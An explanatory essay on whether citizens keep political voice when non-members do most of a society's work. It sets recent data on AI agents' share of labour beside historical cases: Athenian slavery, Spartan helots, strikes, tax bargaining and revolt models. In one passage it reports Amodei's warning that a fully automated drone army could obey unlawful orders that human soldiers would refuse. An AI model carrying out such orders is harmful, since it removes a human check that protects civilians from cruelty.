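# Citizenship and political voice when non-members do most of the work

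## Who counts as a member, and why might it matter who does the work?

Many states have left much of their work to slaves, subject farmers, migrant workers or cross-border commuters who could not vote or become citizens. Historians and political scientists have long studied how this affected the citizens themselves. The question now also bears on artificial intelligence, because of a claim that Dario Amodei stated plainly in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wrote that democracy is "ultimately backstopped by the idea" that the economy cannot run without the bulk of the people. If they lose that economic leverage, he wrote, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working".

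This is partly a claim about the present, that ordinary people have a say in government because the economy cannot do without them, and partly a forecast of what may follow if AI does the work instead. Nobody can check the forecast yet, but we can more or less check what the claim implies about the past. If it is right, citizens of states that ran on other people's work should have had less leverage over their rulers than citizens who did the work themselves.

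### How much work AI does in late 2026

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step work with little human supervision. They do not yet do most of the work in the economy. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. But AI assisted only 6.3% of work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of work hours. Workers estimated those savings themselves. The survey measures people working with AI, so it might barely capture work an agent does alone, such as processing a firm's invoices overnight.

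The St. Louis Fed's survey-based *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The share of workers using AI reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of job tasks. No one reported using it to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients. The time savings are also concentrated among few workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of about 20,000 American workers, found that 55% did not use AI regularly, while the 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

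*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts Census Bureau figures showing that 40.7% of American firms with 250 or more employees used AI in some business function by October 2026. Among smaller firms, the share ranged from 21% to 34%. When the Bureau asked employers the previous winter how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

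Those answers about jobs date from early 2026 or before, and the technology has improved since. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 464* (2026). In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave newer models everyday tasks from their own research group, including graphic design and planning research projects (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two best models averaged 65% on the group's marking scheme. That does not mean AI could take over 65% of the jobs there, since somebody still has to finish work that is two-thirds right.

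*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company ran six hours for every hour employees worked. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, so this does not mean agents did six-sevenths of the work. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

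### Members, voice and leverage

A member is someone whom a political community recognises as a citizen. A non-member lives or works under the community's rule without being a citizen. AI agents resemble non-members in at least one way, since they work but do not vote.

Membership can bring little political power. The franchise, meaning the right to vote and the set of people who hold it, has often been narrower than citizenship. Women in classical Athens could pass citizen status on to their children but could not vote. Political voice, the power to choose, influence and remove those who govern, is broader than the franchise. People without a vote can exercise some voice through petitions or public assemblies, while a ballot with only one candidate gives voters almost none. Good treatment by a government is different from political voice, because a ruler can choose to end that treatment.

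Accountability is how far rulers must answer to citizens and how far citizens can punish them. Leverage is how much a group can hurt rulers by withholding work, taxes, military service or obedience. A group can have one without the other. Dockworkers with no vote can close a port, and voters nobody depends on can still vote out a government as long as it honours the result.

Amodei claims that leverage sustains political voice. Leverage does not create that voice by itself. Sparta's citizens depended for food on the helots, the subject population that farmed their land, but the helots had no vote. The narrower claim worth testing is that people who already have a political voice need leverage to keep it.

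### What people supply to a state, and what they get from it

Rulers need revenue and armed force from people as well as work. Revenue usually means taxes, and armed force means soldiers, police and officials willing to carry out orders. Workers can make trouble by striking, taxpayers by refusing to pay, and soldiers by refusing to fight. These can be different groups of people. Helots did Sparta's farming while its citizens did much of its fighting. In an oil monarchy, foreigners may do the work while oil brings in the money. A citizen who lives on dividends may do no work and pay a lot of tax.

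The sentence about democracy's backstop concerns the economy, so it covers work and, by extension, the taxes on it. Amodei discusses force elsewhere in the essay, where he argues that today's autocracies are limited by their need for humans to carry out orders, because people often balk at cruelty. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to. The arguments about work and force are separate, so one could fail while the other held. Citizens who lost their jobs to machines but still staffed the army would be in a different position from citizens who had lost both roles.

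Citizenship can also bring money and legal protection without political voice. In an invented example, a small island state lives on the fees from a canal run by foreign crews, and the prince pays every citizen $90,000 a year out of the fees. Leila, a citizen, has a large house, good doctors and a court that enforces her contracts. One year the prince halves the payment and gives the difference to his cousins, who already run the ministries. Leila can write him a letter, but the island holds no elections, so she can't vote him out.

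Leila's material welfare is good, since she was rich before the cut and is still comfortable after it. She also has legal rights, because the court protects her property against her neighbours. But she has no voice, and no leverage to demand one, since the canal works without her labour. The cousins add a fourth consideration, the division of power among citizens, because they are citizens like Leila but have much more say.

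People who discuss AI and work often fail to distinguish between these outcomes. Amodei, for instance, proposes long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income, in case AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. This would protect recipients' material welfare, but it would not give them the political voice they would need to stop a later government from cutting it.

The division of power also matters because wealth could become so concentrated that a small group effectively controls government policy, a danger Amodei discusses under the heading of economic power. He points out that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP, that the same share today would be about $600 billion, and that the richest living person already had roughly $700 billion. If a small group did control policy, every citizen might keep the right to vote. Elections would go on, but most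 people's votes would change very little, and anyone who checked only whether parliament had been abolished would miss the problem.

### Added work and displaced work

Work by non-members adds to citizens' work when citizens keep their livelihoods, and displaces it when they lose them. Foreign nurses who staff a new hospital add to the work citizens already do. When a landowner buys slaves and evicts his tenants, the slaves' work displaces the tenants' work.

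Whether the economy still needed citizens' work determines what we can infer from a historical case. If citizens kept working beside slaves and kept their vote, the economy still needed them, so their experience is no evidence against Amodei's claim. If citizens lost their farms and workshops but kept an effective vote for generations, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If citizens lost their political voice while still doing most of the work, something other than lost work must explain the loss.

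So far, AI seems mostly to add to the work people do rather than replace them, with some early signs of displacement among people starting out. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Inside Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring, while the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative. Both studies come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the 58 companies are its customers, so the findings are a poor guide to the average employer. They do point to a kind of displacement that layoff counts miss, in which people are never hired in the first place.

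Forecasts of AI's effect on employment differ a good deal. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, though he said in January 2026 that it was probably not displacing jobs yet.

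A technology tends to lower the value of work it can take over, as the St. Louis Fed economists explain, and to raise the value of work that it cannot do but that still has to get done. A junior programmer might lose a livelihood to the same agents that make a nurse's work worth more. The effect on citizens as a whole would depend on how many of them did each kind of work.

People can have a livelihood without doing work that anybody needs. Amodei suggests that in a very rich economy companies might keep paying employees long after they had stopped producing anything of economic value. By the definition above, AI's work would then count as added, because the employees would still have their incomes. But if they went on strike, nobody would miss their work. The same is true of a citizen with a comfortable government post and little to do. So for any society we should ask both whether citizens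 kept an income and whether anyone would have missed their work.

### The societies

The historical evidence comes mainly from these places:

- Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC was a direct democracy of adult male citizens, who lived among slaves and metics (free resident foreigners who paid a special tax and had no vote).
- Sparta kept its citizens out of farming and trade, and helots grew their food while they trained for war.
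- Rome brought large numbers of slaves to Italy during the last two centuries of the Republic, as its citizens fought wars of conquest abroad.
- In the American South before 1865, enslaved people grew most of the cotton in a society where most white men could vote.
- In the Caribbean sugar colonies, enslaved people far outnumbered the free.
- In Gulf monarchies such as Qatar and Kuwait, foreigners hold most of the jobs, and oil and gas pay for most of the state.
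- Luxembourg is a parliamentary democracy in which foreign residents and commuters from France, Belgium and Germany hold most of the jobs.

Non-members did most of the work in Sparta and the sugar colonies, and do most of it in the Gulf monarchies and Luxembourg. They did not in Athens, where most citizens worked for a living, many on their own farms. Nor did they in the American South as a whole. Enslaved people did nearly all the field work on the big plantations, but most white families owned no slaves and lived by their own labour. Rome is harder to place, since historians disagree about how many slaves Italy held.

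Athens, the best-known case, is limited evidence that citizens can keep their power when others do the work. Its democracy lasted for most of two centuries alongside slavery, but the city still needed its citizens to farm its land and help row its warships.

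## Why would a government listen to people who work and pay taxes?

Athens's need for its citizens' work does not explain their power by itself, since Sparta needed its helots at least as badly. Something has to turn a ruler's need into pressure on the ruler. Social scientists have mostly looked at three candidates: people can stop working, they can hold back taxes, and they can threaten to overthrow the government. (They can also refuse to fight, which raises separate issues because soldiers hold the weapons.)

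### Stopping work

Suppose citizens produce 60% of a country's output, and all of them stop work for ten days. Ten days is about 2.7% of a year, so the strike costs 60% of 2.7%, or roughly 1.6% of a year's output. Many rich countries' economies grow by about that much in a year. If citizens produce only 5% of output, the same strike costs about 0.14%. To cause the same loss as the first strike, they would have to stop work for 120 days, and few households can go four months without wages.

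The sum assumes that everyone joins, that nobody replaces the strikers and that nobody makes up the lost work later. None of these holds in real strikes, so the true loss is often smaller. But the sum also assumes that the rest of the economy carries on as normal, which can make the estimate far too low. In an invented country, 2,000 railway signallers produce 0.1% of output. If half of all production stops when the trains stop, the country loses nearly 1.4% of a year's output in a ten-day strike by the signallers, almost as much as in the general strike by people who produced 60%.

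*Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) traces part of the rise of mass democracy to the way coal was transported. Coal came from a few large fields and travelled by rail and canal to its users, usually along one main route with no way round. Miners, railwaymen and dockers worked at the chokepoints on that route. Miners were also hard to supervise, since they worked in pairs in separate underground chambers and usually decided for themselves where to cut. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike at about three times the average rate for major industries, and at twice the rate of tobacco workers, who had the next highest rate.

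Governments and employers took the threat of strikes seriously. Coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard line and backing labour reforms. After the massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the Rockefeller family, who owned the mines, hired Mackenzie King, later Canada's prime minister, to devise a new way of managing workers. King warned that closing the mines and railways would paralyse a country "more effectively than any blockade in time of war". Mitchell argues that this danger helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and welfare programmes, which they expected to calm the workers.

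Oil needed fewer workers than coal per unit of energy, because underground pressure pushes it to the surface. Those workers were above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines and pumps replaced coal trains, and tankers could change course, so if a strike closed one oilfield, the company could ship from another. A Lebanese official complained in the 1940s that one cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the oil terminal and refinery there. When a group can shut down an economy, its opponents have a strong reason to stop depending on it. American planners helped move western Europe from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its miners.

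Oil still had bottlenecks where workers could stop the flow. In 1948 Iraqi workers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied the fuel for other stations on the pipeline, and posted guards so that no fuel could leave. They held out for two weeks. Then the company forced them out by surrounding K3 with machine guns and armoured cars and cutting off their food. The strikers set out to walk the 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah.

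Mitchell's contrast is more persuasive about how strikes work than about why some countries became democracies. The Ruhr and Kirkuk differed in much more than their fuel. Foreign companies ran Iraq's oilfields, and Britain had occupied the country in 1941, so an Iraqi coal strike might have ended the same way. Coal did not guarantee success either. Britain's General Strike of 1926, called in support of the miners, collapsed after nine days.

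Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) make a much broader comparison in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*. They recorded whether industrial workers, the urban middle classes, rural labourers, an ethnic or religious group, or another group dominated each major mass movement against a government between 1900 and 2006. They then compared how likely democracy was to follow each type of movement, and how likely it was when there was no mass movement. It was most likely when industrial workers dominated. The evidence for middle-class movements was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. The pattern was stronger in urban societies than in rural ones.

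Factory workers might simply organise in countries that were about to become democracies anyway. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, included tests meant to account for this, and the result for industrial workers held up well. That makes coincidence less likely, though statistical adjustment cannot fully replace an experiment.

The result for peasants doesn't fit the simple idea that a strike's power depends on how much output it stops. Peasants in a farming country produce a large share of output, so their refusal to work should do serious damage. But they live far apart, and a family that stops farming may go hungry before people in the capital do. Dahlum and colleagues suggest that peasants lacked either the power to change the regime or the wish to make it democratic. Industrial workers had the support of unions, labour movements abroad and social democratic parties. The comparison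 therefore cannot separate the effect of a strike's economic damage from the effect of the organisation that made the strike possible. In 2011 organised labour was part of the movement in Tunisia, which was a democracy for the next decade. Urban professionals dominated the movement in Egypt, where the army took over in 2013.

These movements were also trying to win democracy, and people with no vote may need to strike to be heard at all. Keeping democracy is different, because people who already have votes, newspapers and courts might manage for some time without strikes.

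### Bargaining over taxes

Collecting taxes by force is slow and expensive, so a ruler who needs money has a reason to offer something in return. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, modeled this exchange with the rise of Western Europe's parliaments in mind. In their model, a government gives taxpayers influence over policy to make them more willing to pay. Their influence depends on how easily they could move their wealth elsewhere.

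Suppose a king taxes a landowner and a merchant at 30%. Each earns 1,000 silver coins a year and opposes a war the king wants to start. The landowner can't move the fields and will pay 300 coins either way. The merchant can send the ships to another port, and if the war goes ahead, the king will collect only 50 coins from what is left behind. Calling off the war would therefore bring the king 250 more coins a year, all from the merchant, so the landowner has no influence despite paying at least as much tax.

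This is a much narrower idea than "no taxation without representation", which suggests that everyone who pays gets a say. Bates and Lien wrote of "specific fractions of the private sector" gaining control over policy, and thought their model helped explain the limits of democracy as well as its origins. A nurse whose employer deducts tax from their pay is more like the landowner than the merchant. Wage earners could supply most of a government's revenue and still have less bargaining power than a few companies that could move their profits abroad.

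The political scientist Margaret Levi gave small taxpayers a larger role in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She called most tax payment "quasi-voluntary compliance" because people choose to pay, but the state will punish them if they don't. They are more willing to pay when they think the government is keeping its side of the bargain and others are paying too.

The second condition matters because no state can check everyone. Suppose a country has a million taxpayers and enough inspectors to investigate 100,000 of them a year. If 5% cheat, the inspectors can investigate all 50,000. If 40% cheat because they think the government is corrupt and everyone else is cheating, the inspectors can investigate only a quarter of them. Cheating then looks safer, and more people try it. So a government has a reason to keep the trust of people who can't move their money elsewhere.

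Levi, Tyler and Sacks (2009) extend the point beyond money in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*. People who believe a government has a right to rule are more likely to pay their taxes, enlist when called on and obey the law. But a government can earn that belief by being honest and competent. A monarchy with honest courts and good roads might collect taxes easily without holding elections, and its taxpayers would then have good treatment but no political voice. Levi also expected rulers to offer the best terms to the largest taxpayers, much as Bates and Lien did.

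Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation in England began as a duty imposed by the Crown, rather than as power that kings short of money for wars had to grant Parliament in exchange for taxes, as the usual account holds. Medieval England was already the most centralised state in Europe, and its Parliament grew out of the king's power to give orders. He summoned nobles, who faced penalties for staying away, and told towns and counties to send representatives whose agreement would bind everybody at home. In France, local groups were strong enough to bargain hard over tax. They resisted the king's demands, and no lasting national system of representation developed.

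Boucoyannis also points out that countries with representative institutions tended to tax their people more heavily, which is odd if parliaments arose to hold taxes down. In the American colonies, Britain demanded taxes and the colonists demanded representation, but the dispute led to a revolution instead of a successful bargain.

This is a strong objection to the claim that parliaments began through tax bargaining, but a weaker one to the claim that taxes help citizens keep a parliament they already have. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may matter more later, when an institution has to survive or take in new groups. Whether modern states that need little tax listen less to their citizens is a separate question, and it is far from settled.

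Boucoyannis's explanation focuses on a different group of taxpayers, the nobles. English nobles had to pay tax, so they had a reason to attend Parliament and try to limit the king. Where nobles escaped taxation, they had less reason to attend, and the assemblies declined. If that is right, ordinary citizens benefit when powerful people pay tax too, because the powerful then want a parliament that works, though they may want it to work mainly for themselves.

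### The threat of revolt

People with no useful work to withhold and nothing to tax can still threaten to revolt. *Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) uses that threat to explain why elites gave poorer people the vote. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2026), a set of lecture slides, presents the simplest version of their model.

A rich minority governs, and a poor majority has no vote. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of the country's income, so the poor receive 1 − θ. The poor can seize everything in a revolution, but the fighting permanently destroys a share μ (mu) of the economy, which leaves them with 1 − μ. They do better by revolting if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, in other words if

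θ > μ.

If μ is 0.6, a revolution destroys 60% of the economy and leaves the poor with 40% of the old income. When θ is 0.5, the poor already receive 50%, so a revolution would make them poorer. When θ is 0.7, they receive only 30%, so a revolution would make them better off. The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they have a strong reason to offer the poor something first.

The obvious way for the rich to prevent a revolt is to promise the poor money. But the poor can revolt only when people can organise, perhaps during a famine or after a lost war. Once the danger is over, the rich have no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this when they hear the promise.

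Some rough arithmetic shows how serious the problem can be. Keep θ at 0.7 and μ at 0.6, and let a chance to revolt come one year in ten. To match what a revolution would bring, the poor need an average of 0.4 of the country's original output a year, or 4.0 over ten years. In the nine quiet years they get 0.3 each, which comes to 2.7. They would need 1.3 in the tenth year, more than the whole country produces. If chances came every second year, the rich could match the revolution by letting the poor have 0.5 in each dangerous year, and could easily afford it. (This treats income in ten years' time as worth as much as income today. Impatient people are easier to buy off.)

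The vote solves the problem by changing who sets taxes in the quiet years. Suppose the rich give the poor the vote, and the new majority chooses taxes that raise its share to 0.45 every year. That is more than the 0.4 the poor would get from a revolution, so they have no reason to revolt. They don't take everything because very heavy taxes would shrink the economy. The rich keep a little over half, whereas a revolution would leave them with nothing.

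Acemoglu's argument implies that people who can always threaten to revolt may not need the vote, since the rich will keep paying them. People who can make that threat only occasionally have the most reason to insist on the vote. Acemoglu also considers the case where the poor punish a broken promise by revolting at the next chance. The rich can then credibly promise more, but still only up to a limit.

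All this explains why a frightened elite might grant the vote. It doesn't explain why the elite wouldn't take the vote back once the threat has passed, because the basic model assumes that the change is permanent. In practice it often isn't, and twentieth-century Argentina went back and forth between elections and coups. Acemoglu distinguishes the power people hold under the law from the power they have in fact, through their numbers, money or ability to organise. For citizens who already have a vote but are losing their leverage, the important question is how long their legal power will last after their actual power has gone.

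In another model from the same lectures, a small group of landowners can spend money to gain power in practice, for instance by lobbying, and each has a large personal stake in the result. When democracy gives citizens an advantage, the landowners spend just enough extra to cancel it. They then decide economic policy as often as they did before, although everybody now has a vote. If democratic institutions limit what the landowners' money can achieve, their spending no longer cancels the whole advantage, and citizens win more often. By this reasoning, a ban on bribery could matter as much as the right to vote.

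Acemoglu adds repression to the simplest version of the model. The rich can pay for repression to prevent a revolt, and they compare that cost with the cost of sharing income or power. More inequality gives the poor more reason to revolt, but also makes democracy more expensive for the rich, because the majority would vote for higher taxes. In this version, democracy emerges only at moderate levels of inequality.

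That complicates any claim that citizens lose all their leverage when their work loses its value. If the income they used to earn goes to owners instead, θ rises, and revolution becomes more attractive while strikes become less effective. With θ at 0.95, a revolt would leave citizens better off even if it destroyed 90% of the economy. The rich would also be willing to spend much more on preventing one. The outcome would then depend on whether a revolt could succeed, which the model can't help determine because it assumes that every revolution succeeds.

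Acemoglu's argument also assumes that people will take part. Most people would rather stay at home and enjoy the results while their neighbours face the police. Acemoglu sets this problem aside, but for real movements it is often the main one. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, in *The Pillars of Protest*, stress that existing organisations help because their members already trust one another and can share information. In Romania in 1989, a small protest in Timișoara spread across the country, and after a week the defence minister ordered the troops to withdraw. Few people had expected the regime to fall so soon.

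Protest may also be getting less effective. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen report that campaigns for democracy have become more common in recent years, but their success rate has started to fall. Dahl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Only a moment in time* that claims of a decline rest largely on descriptive trends, which may not account properly for uncertainty or other causes.

People in the model care only about income. Some of those who demanded the vote surely also wanted to be treated as equals, and some of those who granted it may have come to agree that they should be. Acemoglu doubts that enlightenment explains much, since democracy tended to arrive in the middle of conflict. Elites can also have selfish reasons to extend the vote without any threat of revolt. In one theory Acemoglu mentions, a wider franchise reduces the trade in political favours, which some of the elite found costly.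 In another, extending the vote was part of the elite's investment in an educated workforce. If nobody needed the workers, the second reason would disappear, but the first might remain.

Evidence on the threat of revolt is hard to gather because nobody can directly measure how frightened a government was. Riots are a poor substitute, since a bad harvest might cause both riots and reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (2015) includes an objection from the economist Roger Congleton, who notes that governments between 1830 and 1930 almost always passed liberal reforms under their existing constitutional rules. The threat theory can account for this, since a frightened parliament may still follow its own procedures. It has more difficulty explaining why many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

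Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, which widened the franchise, provides one of the more careful tests of whether governments reform under threat of revolt. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Aidt and Franck (2015) used largely accidental differences in how threatening the unrest looked from each constituency, and concluded that the threat increased support for reform. Saiegh re-examined the results in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*. Aidt and Franck's main estimates were about two to five times as large as simpler estimates from the same data, and Saiegh attributes the gap to how their analysis treated places that responded differently. So the riots may have helped reform less than the original estimates suggest. The Act did not give the rioters the vote, and most farm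 labourers did not get it until 1884.

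## What happened to free citizens in Athens, Sparta and Rome?

Unlike the farm labourers of 1830, male citizens of Athens, Sparta and the Roman Republic had a vote, and they lived among slaves or helots who did much of the work. Athens remained a democracy until a foreign power ended it. Sparta's citizens kept their privileges, but their numbers collapsed. Roman voters continued to win land and cheap grain for a century after they stopped paying direct tax, but then their own generals took control of the state.

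### How much work Athenian slaves did

Nobody knows how many slaves Athens had. Modern estimates run from about 20,000 to 115,000 (Akrigg, *Population Size 2*, 2019), and the ancient totals are less reliable still. One ancient text counts 400,000 slaves in Athens, alongside 21,000 Athenians and 10,000 metics. It also puts 470,000 slaves on the small island of Aegina, which Hansen (2006) calculates is about 5,500 per square kilometre. Hansen calls these totals guesses, "not even guesstimates". The Athenian figures supposedly come from a late fourth-century BC census, but Van Wees argues in *Demetrius and Draco* (2011) that historians have misread its categories and that the 400,000 were "members of households" rather than slaves.

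Another way to estimate the number of slaves is to add up those in jobs that slaves certainly did. By Akrigg's estimate, slaves made up about a third of Athenian warship crews, or some 13,000 men in a fleet of 200 ships. At least 5,000 more attended soldiers on campaign, the silver mines used 11,000 or more at their busiest, and the city owned about 1,000. That makes 30,000 men, not counting women, so the lowest estimates are almost certainly too low.

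A middling guess is that Athens had 50,000 adult male citizens in the 430s BC. If their families included as many adult women, 30,000 slaves would have made up nearly a quarter of all these adults, and 100,000 would have made up half. So citizens and their families may have done most of the work, or only about half of it.

It is much clearer that most citizens worked. In *Athenian Democracy* (1957), the historian A. H. M. Jones disputed the old view that Athenians lived in leisure off the work of their slaves. One of his arguments uses a speech in which Demosthenes describes tax collectors seizing a servant girl "if anyone employed one". Only about 6,000 of 21,000 citizens paid this tax. Jones took the phrase to mean that some of them had no maid, and reasoned that under a quarter of all citizens had one. Akrigg objects that a remark about maids in the 350s is poor evidence about male farm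 slaves 70 years earlier.

Ellen Meiksins Wood argued in *Peasant-Citizen and Slave* (1988) that even a large slave population need not have freed ordinary farmers from work, because most of the slaves could have been in mines, workshops and rich households. Robin Osborne's estimates of the labour needed for the grain harvest, which Akrigg reports, support her argument. Osborne assumed that the richest 3,000 citizens had 15,000 hectares under grain and the other 25,000 had 35,000 hectares between them. The small farms would have needed about 35,000 people at harvest, or 1.4 per citizen, so a man with a wife or a grown son could usually manage. The rich would have needed 15,000 people, or five per citizen.

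Michael Jameson thought that many ordinary Athenian farmers owned slaves. He argued that as the population grew, each field had to feed more people, which took more labour, and a slave could provide it without taking the farmer away from politics and festivals. Akrigg finds this persuasive, though a slave cost about 180 drachmas, more than a labourer might earn in a year. But hardly any historians now believe that slaves let ordinary Athenians live at leisure, even among those who think slavery was widespread.

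Before 594 BC, a poor Athenian who couldn't repay a rich one might have to work for him or face sale abroad. That year, the lawgiver Solon cancelled debts and banned loans secured on the borrower's own body. The historian Moses Finley argued that this reform led rich landowners to buy foreigners, because they still needed workers but could no longer force poor fellow citizens to do the work. He described the result as "the advance, hand in hand, of freedom and slavery".

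An anecdote in Xenophon suggests why landowners couldn't simply hire citizens instead. Eutheros, an Athenian ruined by war, was getting by on manual labour. When Socrates suggested a steadier job as a rich man's farm manager, Eutheros replied that he didn't want to be a slave. He was his own master while he did casual work, and he would have lost that in a permanent job, even a better one.

Finley's order of events is less certain than his point about citizens' attitudes. In *Did Solon Abolish Debt-Bondage?*, Harris (2010) questions whether the reform went as far as Finley believed. Solon may have banned the sale of debtors as slaves but still let creditors make them work off what they owed. The poet Hesiod also took farm slaves for granted about a century before Solon, so landowners did not get the idea of using slaves from the reform. But if Finley is even partly right, slaves took over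 the most dependent kind of work while citizens kept their farms, so the slaves' work was mostly added, in the terms used earlier.

### What poor Athenians supplied

Athens needed its poor citizens most at sea. A trireme, the standard warship, had about 170 rowers, and the city could send out 200 ships. An anonymous critic of the democracy, known as the Old Oligarch, reported the view that the poor deserved political power because they rowed the fleet. Monson (2023) notes in *Taxing Wealth in the Just City* that the same reasoning justified making the rich pay more.

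In 411 BC, oligarchs seized power in Athens while the fleet was at the island of Samos. The rowers there declared their support for democracy and elected their own generals. The new regime lost control of both the fleet and Euboea, an island near Athens, and fell after about four months.

The navy can't fully explain Athenian democracy. In 404 BC Sparta won its long war with Athens, let it keep only twelve ships, and backed a junta of thirty men. Exiled democrats gathered an army, beat the junta's troops at the port of Piraeus and restored democracy the next year, even though Athens had almost no fleet. Slavery had little to do with the end of democracy in 322 BC, which came after Macedonia had beaten Athens on land and sea. The victors limited political rights to men with at least 2,000 drachmas of property, which excluded more than half the citizens.

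Poor Athenians paid little direct tax. The city relied on harbour dues, silver that slaves mined at Laurion, tribute from subject cities (until 404 BC), and the rich, who paid a war tax and had to fund warships and festivals. Many poor citizens therefore had political power without providing much revenue, which fits poorly with the theory of tax bargaining.

The democracy also paid citizens to take part. Juries of several hundred men tried generals and politicians as well as thieves, and a lottery filled most offices. From about the 450s jurors received two obols a day, and later three, which was about half of what builders on the Erechtheum temple earned. The pay was too low to live on comfortably, but it helped a potter serve on a jury for a day. Ancient and modern critics have said that the empire paid for all this. Jones answered that Athens began paying people to attend its assembly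 only after it had lost the empire.

Athenians were less generous about who could become a citizen. Before 451 BC a man needed only an Athenian father, but a law that Pericles proposed that year required an Athenian mother too. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, attributes the law to the number of citizens, and some historians suspect that citizens wanted to share the benefits of empire among fewer people. Six years after the law, an Egyptian ruler sent the citizens a gift of grain. Plutarch reports that the review of who qualified for a share removed almost 5,000 people from the rolls, though his figures are doubtful. Pericles's own son with his partner Aspasia did not qualify for citizenship because she came from Miletus, and Pericles eventually had to ask the assembly to make him a citizen.

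It also stopped metic families from marrying into citizenship, which had been their easiest way to become Athenian. A metic man paid a tax of twelve drachmas a year, needed a citizen as sponsor, and served in the army, but normally couldn't own land. A metic banker could become far richer than most voters but still couldn't vote. Freed slaves usually became metics too, and Akrigg thinks citizens saw the status as slightly servile. The political theorist Michael Walzer has compared metics to modern guest workers.

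Athens gave some routine government work to slaves. Public slaves kept records and helped magistrates with accounts. In the fifth century, archers from Scythia, north of the Black Sea, kept order at public meetings. A law of 375 BC stationed a slave in the marketplace to test silver coins and set a penalty of fifty lashes if he neglected his duty.

In *Democracy's Slaves* (2017), the French historian Paulin Ismard argues that Athenian citizens gave expert posts to slaves to keep expertise separate from political power. Most officials served for a single year. A citizen who ran the archive for twenty years would have known far more than they did, and could have turned that knowledge into power. A slave might know just as much, but he couldn't speak in the assembly or stand for office.

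The theory fits how Athens worked, but no surviving Athenian text states it as a policy. Simpler explanations are that slaves were available and that citizens disliked taking orders in a permanent job. Some citizens did do such work. The politician Aeschines had been a clerk, and Demosthenes sneered at him for it. Public slaves did not weaken citizens' control of the state, because citizens chosen by election or lot gave them orders and could have them whipped.

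### Sparta's shrinking citizen body

Spartan citizens did no farming. Helots worked their land in Laconia, the region around Sparta, and in Messenia to the west, and handed over part of the harvest. The poet Tyrtaeus says the Messenians gave half. Free non-citizens in the surrounding towns did the crafts and trade. The historian Herodotus says 5,000 Spartan citizens went to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC with seven helots each. The ratio may be exaggerated, but it shows that Greeks thought the helots heavily outnumbered their masters.

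Spartan citizens had some political voice. Their assembly voted on war and peace by shouting, and each year it elected five ephors, officials who could prosecute even the two kings. Aristotle complained that ephors were often poor men who took bribes, which suggests that poor citizens could win the office. But ordinary citizens could not put proposals to the assembly, and a council of elders who served for life strongly influenced what it could decide.

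Sparta's citizens also had to guard against the helots, who grew their food. This dependence gave the helots leverage, but the Spartans responded with terror rather than concessions. Each year the ephors declared war on the helots so that a Spartan could kill one without religious guilt. Thucydides reports that the Spartans once invited helots who had fought well to come forward for their freedom, picked about 2,000, and then killed them.

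Every Spartan citizen had to belong to a mess, a dining group of about fifteen men, and bring it food each month. A man who could not contribute lost his citizenship. Plutarch gives the monthly due as one large measure of barley meal, with wine, cheese and figs. He also describes a traditional farm that brought its owner 82 measures of barley a year. Many historians doubt that such standard farms existed, but his figures show how inheritance could ruin a family. If the owner had two sons, and each of them had two sons, equal division would leave each grandson with 20.5 measures. After giving twelve to the mess, he would have 8.5 left, less than the twelve Plutarch allows for a wife, and he would still owe the wine, cheese and figs. Unless he married an heiress, he would struggle to support a household and remain a citizen.

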